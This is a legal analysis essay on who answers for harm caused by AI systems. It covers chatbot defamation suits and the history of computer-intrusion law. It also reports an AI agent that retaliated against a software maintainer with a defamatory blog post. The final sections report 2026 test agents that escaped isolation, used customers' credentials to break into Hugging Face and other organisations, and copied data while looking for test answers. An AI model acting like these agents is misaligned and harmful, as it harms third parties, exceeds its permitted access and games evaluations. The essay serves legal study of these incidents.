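The first ground depends heavily on who Riehl was. He sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots invent things and had seen OpenAI's warnings, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). He also admitted that he had not believed the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). A landlord looking up a prospective tenant would have much less reason to doubt the output. The ruling on fault matters more for other victims, because much of its reasoning would apply regardless of who read the output.

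### Fault when nobody wrote the words

In a suit against a newspaper, the claimant can ask what the reporter checked and what the editor knew. Nobody at OpenAI saw the sentences about Walters before Riehl did. A claimant suing over a chatbot's statement therefore has to find fault in the chatbot's design or in the company's response to a complaint.

Walters's lawyer made the design argument, saying that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others", as the ABA Journal reported. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent simply because it knows it can make mistakes. She relied on expert evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors, and on OpenAI's warnings to users. In her view, the opposite rule would make companies liable without fault (Thyagarajan, 2025, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over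 inaccurate ChatGPT response*).

Being the best in an industry does not prove reasonable care, since the whole industry may be careless. A future claimant would do better to name a precaution the company could have taken, such as preventing the chatbot from accusing a named person of a crime unless it can link to a source.

Walters argued that OpenAI's warnings showed actual malice, because a company that constantly tells users its product makes things up must know that it is circulating falsehoods. He compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…" According to AEI, Cason wanted evidence that somebody at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false.

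That requirement is so hard to meet because a chatbot's maker can expect some answers to be false and still have good reason to think that any single answer is true. If a chatbot were wrong in one answer out of a hundred, for example, its maker could expect a million false answers in every hundred million. A test based on one statement at a time suits an editor, who reviews statements individually, but it can leave a company blameless for errors it fully expected.

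### Starbuck, Wolf River and the effect of a complaint

Robby Starbuck, an activist against corporate diversity programmes, has sued two AI companies. He alleged that Meta's chatbot falsely placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. According to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise on political bias, so no court ruled on the claim.

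In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for $15 million over 22 statements, including claims that he had been accused of raping a minor and had shot a man in the leg. He says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before any of the 22 appeared. This gives him an argument that Walters lacked, because a company that has received a complaint can no longer say it was unaware of the problem.

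On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She said that when a public figure sues an organisation, the required state of mind must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. Google objected that its lawyers do not run its AI. Adams replied that creating and managing such tools is a team effort, and that she could not yet rule out that the legal department shared responsibility for policing the tools' output.

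The ruling is an early and limited success for Starbuck, because at this stage Adams had to accept his factual allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win. To succeed at trial, Starbuck must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Some of his present evidence is poor. He relies on statements by Google's chatbot that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google reasonably objected that he treats the chatbot as unreliable about him but reliable about itself. Google's internal records should be far better evidence of how many users received the falsehoods and whether there was any deliberate bias.

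Even if the complaint theory works, it does little for the first person harmed by an error or for anyone unaware of it. Complaining about one accusation also may not prevent the next, because a chatbot can invent a different one each time.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger case on some of these points. It sued Google in March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Customers had cancelled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reported that executives found the claim in the AI-written summary above Google's search results, then tried and failed to correct it with Google's tools.

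The only person known to have read the story about Walters didn't believe it, whereas Wolf River can point to customers who believed the statements about it and left. Wolf River may also need to prove only negligence if the court treats it as a private figure. No ruling on the merits was known as of early December 2026.

### Whose information is a model's output?

The Section 230 shield covers only information from "another information content provider". The statute defines a provider as any person or entity responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. ChatGPT's account of a lawsuit against Walters did not come from anyone's website, so OpenAI looks at least partly responsible for creating it. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

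The argument for applying Section 230 is that a model builds its answers from other people's writing in response to users' requests. This has some force if a summary accurately repeats a false statement from a website, but very little if the model generated the false statement itself. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion against Starbuck, and accepted for that motion that AI output can be defamatory. No American court seems to have settled whether Section 230 covers such output. A 2023 Senate bill to exclude generative AI from its protection did not pass.

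A Munich court, applying European law, held Google liable for an AI summary that linked two publishing companies to a fraud based on a warning notice about a different company. Google relied on the protection search engines have when they list other people's content, according to UTS (2026). PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026) reports that the court found the summary to be an independent answer rather than a list of links, because it combined material from several sources into a structure none of them had. Google plans to appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

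### A false murder conviction as inaccurate data

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story did include the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

The Austrian privacy group noyb went to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 instead of helping him sue. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleged a breach of Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate, and asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model.

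This label removes several of the obstacles that Walters faced. In a defamation suit, Holmen would generally have to show that somebody else had read the story, and the known exchange with the chatbot was his own. Under the accuracy rule, he doesn't have to prove that, financial loss, or what anyone at OpenAI knew, and the authority investigates for him.

However, the complaint was still pending when noyb published its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) in August 2026. The Norwegian authority had passed it to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU regulator for OpenAI, which had taken over by June 2025, according to noyb's case page (noyb, 2025). The Irish regulator had settled another complaint about OpenAI in May 2025, nineteen months after it was filed in the Netherlands (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

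Even a favourable decision might be hard to carry out. In an earlier case over a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could block answers to certain prompts but could not correct the information in the system. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports that OpenAI has since updated the model that answered Holmen, but that the false data may remain inside it.

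Courts can also overturn regulators' decisions. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR breaches, but a Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports. Complaining under data protection law instead of defamation law gave Holmen an investigator he did not have to pay, but it did not get him a quick remedy.

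### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

OpenAI and Google are easy to identify, but Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, did not know who was behind the attack on him. In February 2026 he closed a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires that a human understand any new code. The agent then searched for information about him and published a long blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. Shambaugh wrote in his first account, copied in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the post presented invented details as fact.

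The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. A text file called SOUL.md set its personality. The person who ran it later came forward anonymously and called it a "social experiment". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said most of their messages to the agent were only a few words long. Shambaugh quotes the statement in a further post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

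SOUL.md contained no instruction to harm anyone, and it included an instruction not to be "an asshole". It also included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when those two lines were added.

The operator is the most plausible publisher for a defamation claim, because they told the agent to set up a blog and post often, and gave it the means to do so. The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. The rule that makes employers liable for their staff does not fit well, because it normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and the law does not recognise that software can commit one. Shambaugh would probably have to prove that the operator was personally at fault.

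The table combines his estimates of what happened with how a court might see the operator's fault.

| What may have happened | Shambaugh's estimate | Negligence | Knowing or reckless falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and posted the attack without instructions | 75% | Arguable, especially if the operator wrote the combative lines | Hard to prove |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | Likely | Depends on what the operator knew about the facts |
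| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | Likely | Depends on what the writer knew about the facts |

If Shambaugh is right about the first row, negligence would be the main issue. The operator could argue that this kind of attack was new and therefore hard to foresee, but that defence will weaken as such incidents become better known. Shambaugh could reply that anyone who lets software publish about real people should read what it writes. He could also point out that, after the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to "act more professional" and kept it running for six days after the attack appeared. As with Starbuck's letters to Google, fault may be easier to show once the defendant knows about the problem.

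Much of the post might not be defamatory. Calling a man prejudiced or insecure is usually opinion, which American law protects, and the post was right that Shambaugh rejected the code because an AI submitted it. The invented details are a better basis for a claim. Shambaugh would find it easier than Walters did to show that readers believed what was written about him. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his account of the episode, reports that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

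### Whom he could turn to

To sue the operator, Shambaugh would first have to identify them, probably by suing an unnamed defendant and asking a court to order GitHub, where the agent had its account, to hand over records. He had found clues to the operator's location but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. The companies behind the language models would be hard to sue, because the operator had switched between several companies' models and no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

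GitHub would probably rely on Section 230. An inventive lawyer might argue that this immunity applies only if another "person or entity" is responsible for the content, and that an agent is neither. A court could preserve the immunity by treating the operator as at least partly responsible for the post. GitHub could still choose to remove the post, but no agency could order GitHub to remove it for being false.

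In practice, Shambaugh got most of his remedy by asking for it. He publicly told his side and asked the operator to shut down the agent, which then stopped posting on GitHub. He also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. This depended on an operator who was willing to respond, and on a victim who could write well and had an audience.

Shambaugh had a much easier time with a conventional publisher. The news site Ars Technica covered the story with AI-generated quotations that he had never written or said. After he complained on his blog, the site admitted the fabrication and retracted the article, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists among its reports. Ars Technica had editors, published standards and a reputation to protect, while the person who ran MJ Rathbun was anonymous and had no public reputation at stake.

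Delaware officials have proposed a legal form that would give autonomously run firms corporate personhood, according to Claims Journal (2026). This could give some future victims an entity to sue, but a hobbyist who wants to stay anonymous would have little reason to register an agent.

### Can courts manage this case by case?

The argument for leaving false statements to the courts is that judges can adapt old rules to new facts without waiting for a legislature. They have already begun to distinguish cases where the reader had seen warnings from cases where the company had received complaints, and lists of links from invented answers. A mistaken ruling by one trial judge does limited damage because other courts need not follow it. Relying on courts also avoids giving a government agency the power to decide which statements about politicians are true, a serious concern when many claimants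 are political figures.

But courts can adapt only if people pursue cases to judgment. PPC Land counted at least six American defamation suits over AI output in two years. Meta's settlement set no precedent, and Adams expressly avoided the novel questions in Starbuck's case. By late 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, and no later award is known.

The people who sue are also unusual. Walters has a national radio audience, Starbuck is a well-known activist and Wolf River is a business that can measure its losses in contracts. noyb observes that enforcing privacy rights is often too complicated and expensive for individuals, and the same is true of defamation suits. If a suit costs $100,000 and has a one in five chance of success, it makes financial sense only if winning would bring in more than $500,000. A lawyer might accept a share of the winnings instead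 of a fee, but only if the defendant can pay, as Google can. A hobbyist running an agent may not have the money.

Wider access to a remedy is a better argument for an agency than speed. The Munich publishers obtained their ruling within five months of the last search the court examined, while Holmen's complaint to a regulator was still undecided after seventeen months. But the publishers needed lawyers, and a charity acted for Holmen against a company that many individuals could not afford to sue. An office like Australia's eSafety could offer similar help to people who have no charity to act for them, for example by ordering companies to correct false criminal accusations whether or not they were at fault. If an agent like MJ Rathbun made the false statement, the office would still have to find the agent's operator or persuade the host to act.

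## How computer intrusion became a crime of its own

Legislatures made computer intrusion its own offence decades ago, whereas they have mostly left false statements by chatbots to existing law. Prosecutors first charged intruders with older crimes such as theft and forgery. After courts rejected some of those charges, legislatures made it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The main American law of this kind is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and much of the debate about AI agents that break into computers now centres on it.

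### Stealing computer time

In 1974 Charles Lund, a doctoral student in statistics at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, used the university's computer for his dissertation without permission because his adviser had neglected to arrange access. An investigator found him with seven keys to other users' post boxes. The computer centre's director counted $5,065 of unauthorised charges to the accounts linked to those boxes and thought Lund might have used as much as $26,384.16 of computer time. A trial judge convicted him of grand larceny.

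In *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977), the Supreme Court of Virginia reversed the conviction. Larceny meant taking goods and carrying them away, which was impossible with computer time, and Virginia's statutes did not mention unauthorised use. The print-outs were physical objects, but the director had testified that they were worth "whatever scrap paper is worth", and the court refused to value them by what they had cost to produce.

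Virginia's legislature responded in 1978 by making computer time and services property, according to Virginia CLE's *Virginia Business Torts* (2019). A separate Computer Crimes Act followed in 1984, but the Virginia Code's *Property capable of embezzlement* (2014) still listed "computer services" among the things a person could steal. Much as it had extended property law to computer services, the legislature later widened its revenge porn law to cover deepfakes.

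Other courts were more willing to call data or computer use property, but they struggled to explain what the owner had lost, because copying a program leaves the original in place. The American law professor Orin Kerr found in *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003) that the outcome usually depended on whether the court saw real harm.

| Case | What the defendant did | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seidlitz* (1978) | Copied a former employer's valuable software for his own business | Wire fraud | Conviction upheld |
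| *Girard* (1979) | Took files identifying undercover drug agents, planning to sell them | Theft of government property | Conviction upheld |
| *Collins* (1995) | Stored documents about ballroom dancing on a classified computer | Theft of government property | Conviction for the computer use reversed |
| *Czubinski* (1997) | Looked up acquaintances' tax records out of curiosity | Wire fraud | Conviction reversed |

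These results seem sensible, but Kerr objects that nobody could predict them from the definition of theft. Trespass and burglary described the intrusion better, but both generally required the defendant to physically enter the property. Kerr found no prosecution for computer misuse under either.

### A forged instrument in Britain

British prosecutors tried to treat computer intrusion as forgery. Between October 1984 and January 1985, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold used other people's customer numbers and passwords to enter Prestel, an information service that British Telecom ran over telephone lines. They altered stored data and ran up charges on customers' accounts, mainly to demonstrate their skill.

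Under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, a forger makes a "false instrument" for a person or machine to accept as genuine. The instrument can be a disc, tape or other device that records or stores information. The two men had only typed in stolen details, and the trial judge had to ask prosecutors at the end of their case what the false instrument was. The Crown later argued that the instrument was part of Prestel's own computer while that part briefly held the number and password to check them.

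A jury convicted both men, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, agreed in *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988). Lord Brandon reasoned that recording or storing information means keeping it for an appreciable time, whereas Prestel's computer erased the details after checking them. The Court of Appeal had also pointed out the absurdity that the forged instrument and the machine it supposedly deceived were the same thing. It said that the men had gained access by a trick, that this was not a crime, and that the legislature should decide whether to make it one.

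Parliament made unauthorised access a crime in the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The basic offence is to make a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. It originally carried up to six months in prison. The maximum was five years for someone who sought access to commit a further serious crime, or who deliberately altered data without authority. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that the defendant had made a false instrument, and the basic offence required no proof of damage, but they still had to prove what the defendant intended and knew. Parliament has since raised the penalties and added offences, including one for supplying hacking tools, but the basic offence still works this way.

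### Breaking and entering by telephone

In the United States, Florida passed the first state computer crime statute in 1978, and Congress passed a federal one in 1984. A House committee compared the federal offence to "breaking and entering".

Donald Ingraham, a state prosecutor, had explained the appeal of that comparison in 1980. He imagined a country without burglary laws, where a man who broke into a shop could be charged only with stealing the use of its floor space. The shopkeeper would have to calculate what the space was worth, even though his real complaint was the break-in. Lund's prosecutors had faced almost the same difficulty.

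Some scholars thought the new laws unnecessary because most computer crimes closely resembled older ones. One of them, Joseph Olivenbaum, proposed repealing the federal statute and prosecuting hackers for trespass. Kerr replied that there is no general federal trespass law. Kerr's reply works for federal law, but the states had trespass laws and could have widened them.

The 1984 law covered only national security secrets, financial records and government computers. In 1986 Congress broadened it through the CFAA, which added offences of computer fraud, damage and trafficking in passwords. A 1996 amendment extended the law to "protected computers", a term that Kerr says includes essentially every computer connected to the internet. This was layering, in which Congress added each new offence to the same idea of unauthorised access.

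Congress named the Secret Service as an investigator of computer intrusion, alongside "any other agency having such authority", according to govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, also investigated credit card fraud. Congress had made both offences federal crimes in the same 1984 law, and they are next to each other in the federal code's chapter on fraud, so the fraud label may explain the choice of agency better than the comparison with burglary does. The FBI could already investigate under its general powers, but Congress did not name it in the statute until 2001, when it gave the FBI the lead in espionage and national security cases.

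### How private lawsuits widened a crime

Since 1994, people who suffer damage or loss from a CFAA violation have also been able to sue the violator. They can seek compensation and an injunction, but only if the case involves certain kinds of harm, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year or a physical injury.

Companies soon used this right against competitors. In 2000 a court held that Verio had accessed the website of Register.com, which sold domain names, without authorisation by searching it with a robot against the company's wishes. A year later, another court decided that collecting information from a travel company's public website could exceed authorised access if it broke a contract. In 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA after Perplexity's AI agent shopped on Amazon's site.

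Kerr worried that judges usually give the same words the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. A company that wanted to keep out a rival's software could therefore win a ruling that made ordinary users criminals. If breaking a website's terms of service counts as unauthorised access, lying about one's age on a dating site might count too.

### A worm that spread too fast

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security without disrupting anyone's work. The worm got into computers by exploiting errors in two common programs, using trusted connections between computers and guessing passwords.

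Morris programmed the worm to check whether a computer already had a copy and, if it did, usually not to add another. Because an administrator could have blocked the worm by making a computer falsely report that it had a copy, Morris made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported having one. At that rate, a computer checked 700 times would acquire about 100 extra copies, and Morris badly underestimated how often the checks would happen. Machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the worm.

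The 1986 law applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes damage. Morris argued that the word "intentionally" covered the damage too. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The 1984 version had placed a mental requirement before both the access and damage phrases, but in 1986 Congress placed it only before the access phrase. A Senate report supported Morris's reading by describing the target as people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data. The judges gave more weight to the change in wording and upheld his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

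He also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to send email and look up users on other computers. The court answered that he had used neither the email program nor the user-lookup program for its intended function.

The lawyer Mark Rasch, quoted by the National Academies Press, warned that under the 1986 wording a person with permission to use a computer might escape liability even if he planted a virus to destroy everything on it. Congress rewrote the damage offence in 1994 and again in 1996, and it now has three levels.

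| What a prosecutor must prove | Maximum sentence for a first offence |
|---|---|
| The defendant knowingly sent a program or command and intended unauthorised damage | Usually 10 years if it caused a listed harm, such as $5,000 in losses; otherwise 1 year |
| The defendant intentionally gained unauthorised access and recklessly caused damage | 5 years if it caused a listed harm; otherwise 1 year |
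| The defendant intentionally gained unauthorised access and caused damage and loss | 1 year |

The rule from *Morris* survives at the lowest level, where a prosecutor need not prove any fault about the damage. Today, Morris might well face the middle charge, because he foresaw the danger of multiple copies and overrode his own safeguard. But he designed his program to enter other people's computers. If someone runs software for a different purpose and it unexpectedly breaks into a computer, none of the three levels clearly applies.

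### What counts as a locked door

Kerr's main criticism of the trespass model is that it seems clear only because people understand fences and doors. Someone who requests a login page has sent a command to a computer and received a reply, which could count as access. But the request could also be compared to walking up to a locked door, which would not. The Kansas Supreme Court faced this question in 1996, in the case of a man named Allen who had repeatedly dialled a telephone company's computers. Investigators could prove only that he had seen the password prompt, and the court held that this was not access.

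Authorisation is even harder to define. Kerr imagines a student researching the Ku Klux Klan who opens a Klan website by falsely clicking to confirm that she is a white supremacist, and then guesses a password to enter a university's site. Both owners tried to keep her out, but she got past the first with a false promise and the second with a false identity. Kerr proposed that only getting round a technical barrier, such as a password, should be a crime.

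Kerr's rule gives ordinary users fair warning, but it protects careless owners poorly. He accepts that a stranger who reads patients' files over a hospital's unencrypted wireless network would not be guilty of unauthorised access. He also accepts that an employee who copies his employer's files before leaving to start a rival firm would have to be charged with something else, such as stealing trade secrets.

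In a later essay, *Norms of Computer Trespass*, Kerr argued that when a computer's owner requires a login, access is unauthorised unless it is by the authenticated user "or his agent". Courts may now have to decide whether software that logs in with its user's password counts as such an agent.

The Supreme Court read the CFAA narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, was caught in an FBI sting after searching a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. He was charged with exceeding authorised access, which the CFAA defines as using permitted access to obtain information that a person is "not entitled so to obtain".

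The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, took "so" to mean "by using that computer". Van Buren was entitled to obtain licence records through the database, so his motive did not matter. She noted that in 1986 Congress had removed wording about using access for improper purposes. The government's reading could also have made it a crime for an employee to read the news on a work computer. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, compared Van Buren to a valet who may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride.

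Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, welcomed the decision but said that it "doesn't answer everything". The Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers limit a person's access, or whether contracts and policies can too. *Van Buren* was the Court's first major decision on the CFAA, 37 years after the original law. Courts have been slow to clarify the law partly because they depend on prosecutions to bring them cases, and there are few prosecutions and most defendants plead guilty. In 2003 Kerr put federal convictions for unauthorised access at about sixty a year.

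### A new offence with the same enforcers

Legislators moved beyond theft and forgery fairly easily. Virginia changed its law a year after *Lund*, and Britain two years after the Lords' decision. No agency or industry had organized itself around the crime of stealing computer time, so Pierson's mechanisms had little to reinforce. The access offence has lasted much longer. By 2002 more than forty countries besides the United States had one, and Congress has repeatedly amended its version without replacing it. That is consistent with path dependence, but the offence may also have survived because it describes most hacking well.

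The new offences changed what prosecutors had to prove much more than they changed who handled intrusions. Prosecutors brought the cases against Lund, Gold and Schifreen under the old laws and the case against Morris under a new one. Each time, they needed a person to charge and acted after the intrusion.

The CFAA gave no agency the power to inspect the faulty programs that Morris exploited or order their repair. In 2001 Congress also barred lawsuits under the Act for the "negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software. This limit is defensible because all complex software contains errors, and its makers could otherwise face a claim after every break-in. But unless another law gives victims a claim against the manufacturer, they can sue only the intruder, who may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

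After the Morris worm, the Defense Department funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to attacks, but the centre could not compel anyone to act. The FTC later used its existing powers to sue companies with poor data security. Both efforts focused on protecting computers, and neither made anyone responsible for checking a program like Morris's before its author released it.

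## AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed intrusions by their models. Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to address computer intrusion, so it was the obvious law to apply. But its access offences require an intentional act, and no evidence has emerged that anyone told the agents to break in.

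### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had entered its systems. The company did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible. It had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

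The main intrusion began on 10 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents used the credentials of Hugging Face customers, ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, some of which they copied into a public dataset. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

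Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the break-in. The company says that a monitoring alert on 19 July led it to the break-in and that it then told Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that Hugging Face informed OpenAI. Either way, OpenAI seems to have learned of the break-in only after Hugging Face had stopped it.

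Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered three other organisations' systems. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that some of the prompts had told the models that everything around them was a simulation, but a configuration error made this untrue. Associated Press' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that Meta said one of its models had hacked another company after a "misconfiguration", and that Google had made a similar disclosure by late September.

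On 29 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI said its models had also accessed Australian government systems. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) cited that report when it called such hacks "seemingly routine". According to Xinhua, California's complaint adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, of which it had publicly disclosed 27. These incidents were not necessarily break-ins, because an agent can escape control without entering anyone else's computer.

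### The CFAA's easier elements

To convict someone of the CFAA's basic offence, a prosecutor must show that a person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information. Anyone who sues must also show a loss of at least $5,000 or another harm listed in the Act.

Authorisation and information are easy to establish in the Hugging Face case. The company had not let the agents in, and they got past real technical barriers, so their access would be unauthorised even under Kerr's narrow rule. They also obtained private data. Loss is nearly as easy to establish, because the CFAA counts the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, and reconstructing 17,000 events almost certainly cost more than the required $5,000.

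According to Techdirt, a charge is less likely than it was after the Morris worm because there was no real damage. That is a sensible prediction about prosecutors' priorities, but the lack of damage would not be a defence to the basic offence, which requires no minimum loss.

### Whose intent?

Morris lost because the law required intent only for the entry, not for the damage. No human seems to have intended the entry at Hugging Face, so the same requirement would help OpenAI.

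| Whose intent might count | What they seem to have aimed at | Difficulty for a prosecutor |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who ran the test | Attacks on practice software inside the test | They did not choose Hugging Face as a target |
| OpenAI as a company | The same as its staff | Courts normally find a company's intent in its employees |
| The agents | Hugging Face's data | The law does not treat software as a person |

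Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told CyberScoop that he would not look to the CFAA for these hacks. The department expects its prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. This requirement comes from the department's manual for prosecutors, although CyberScoop presents it as part of the statute. The department could therefore change it without Congress, but prosecutors would still have to prove intentional access.

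The privacy lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agent broke into another organisation's computers could claim surprise. He told CyberScoop that after several incidents, another one is "at a minimum knowing". His argument becomes more persuasive with each disclosure, but a company can know that its agent might break in somewhere without intending it to. The access offence has required intent since 1986, when Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally", partly to protect people who enter a computer by mistake. Kajunju's reasoning would fit a company that expected a particular intrusion and let the agent continue.

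### Why Perplexity did not access Amazon

On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent. The agent was the assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. It can shop on Amazon for a user who is logged in there. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out and had tried to block it, but Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself.

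Amazon sued in November 2025, and a district judge granted a preliminary injunction the following March. In her view, a user's permission could not replace Amazon's. The appeals court lifted the injunction because it thought Amazon was unlikely to win. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the court broke down a shopping request:

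1. The user's browser loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for using the page.
4. The assistant carries out the instructions in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so the court held that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers directly. It then considered whether Perplexity had used the assistant as a tool to enter them, and decided that the user had done so instead. The assistant itself could not be the one accessing them, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read that word to mean a person. The judges wrote, "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

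The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Like Kerr in 2003, the judges worried that a company's win in a civil case could expose ordinary users to prosecution. But the ruling does not remove that risk, because it treats the user as the person who accesses the site. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting below McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue its customers. A customer who logs in to her own account has a good defence under *Van Buren*, though she may still have broken Amazon's terms of service.

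An earlier Ninth Circuit decision seemed to favour Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook members' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the members had given permission. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that the judges focused on authorisation and assumed that the company itself had accessed Facebook. In the Perplexity case, access was the main dispute.

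### What the court left open

In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the court considered only the CFAA and a similar California law, and it ruled on Amazon's chances of success, not on the final merits. It left open tort claims and said that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute lets retailers bar traffic from such agents.

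The judges also limited the ruling to the way this assistant worked. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website's servers more directly. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises companies to avoid direct connections between their computers and the sites their agents use. A company could follow that advice without changing what its agent does on the site, which is a weakness in a test that depends heavily on whose computer sends the request.

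Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then returned to the lower court with new allegations. It alleges that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's, contrary to what Perplexity told the appeals judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can prove this, the ruling will lose its main factual basis.

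### An agent without a customer

The Ninth Circuit could name the user because a user had sent the assistant to Amazon. Nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

| Question | Morris's worm | Perplexity's assistant | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person choose to enter outside computers? | Yes, Morris | Yes, the user | No, as far as is known |
| Who had permission? | Morris had accounts on some of the computers | The user had an Amazon account | Nobody |
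| Whose computer made contact? | Computers the worm had already entered | The user's | OpenAI's, partly through other services |
| What was the harm? | Crashed computers and repair costs | Mainly lost control over the store | Copied data and the cost of the response |

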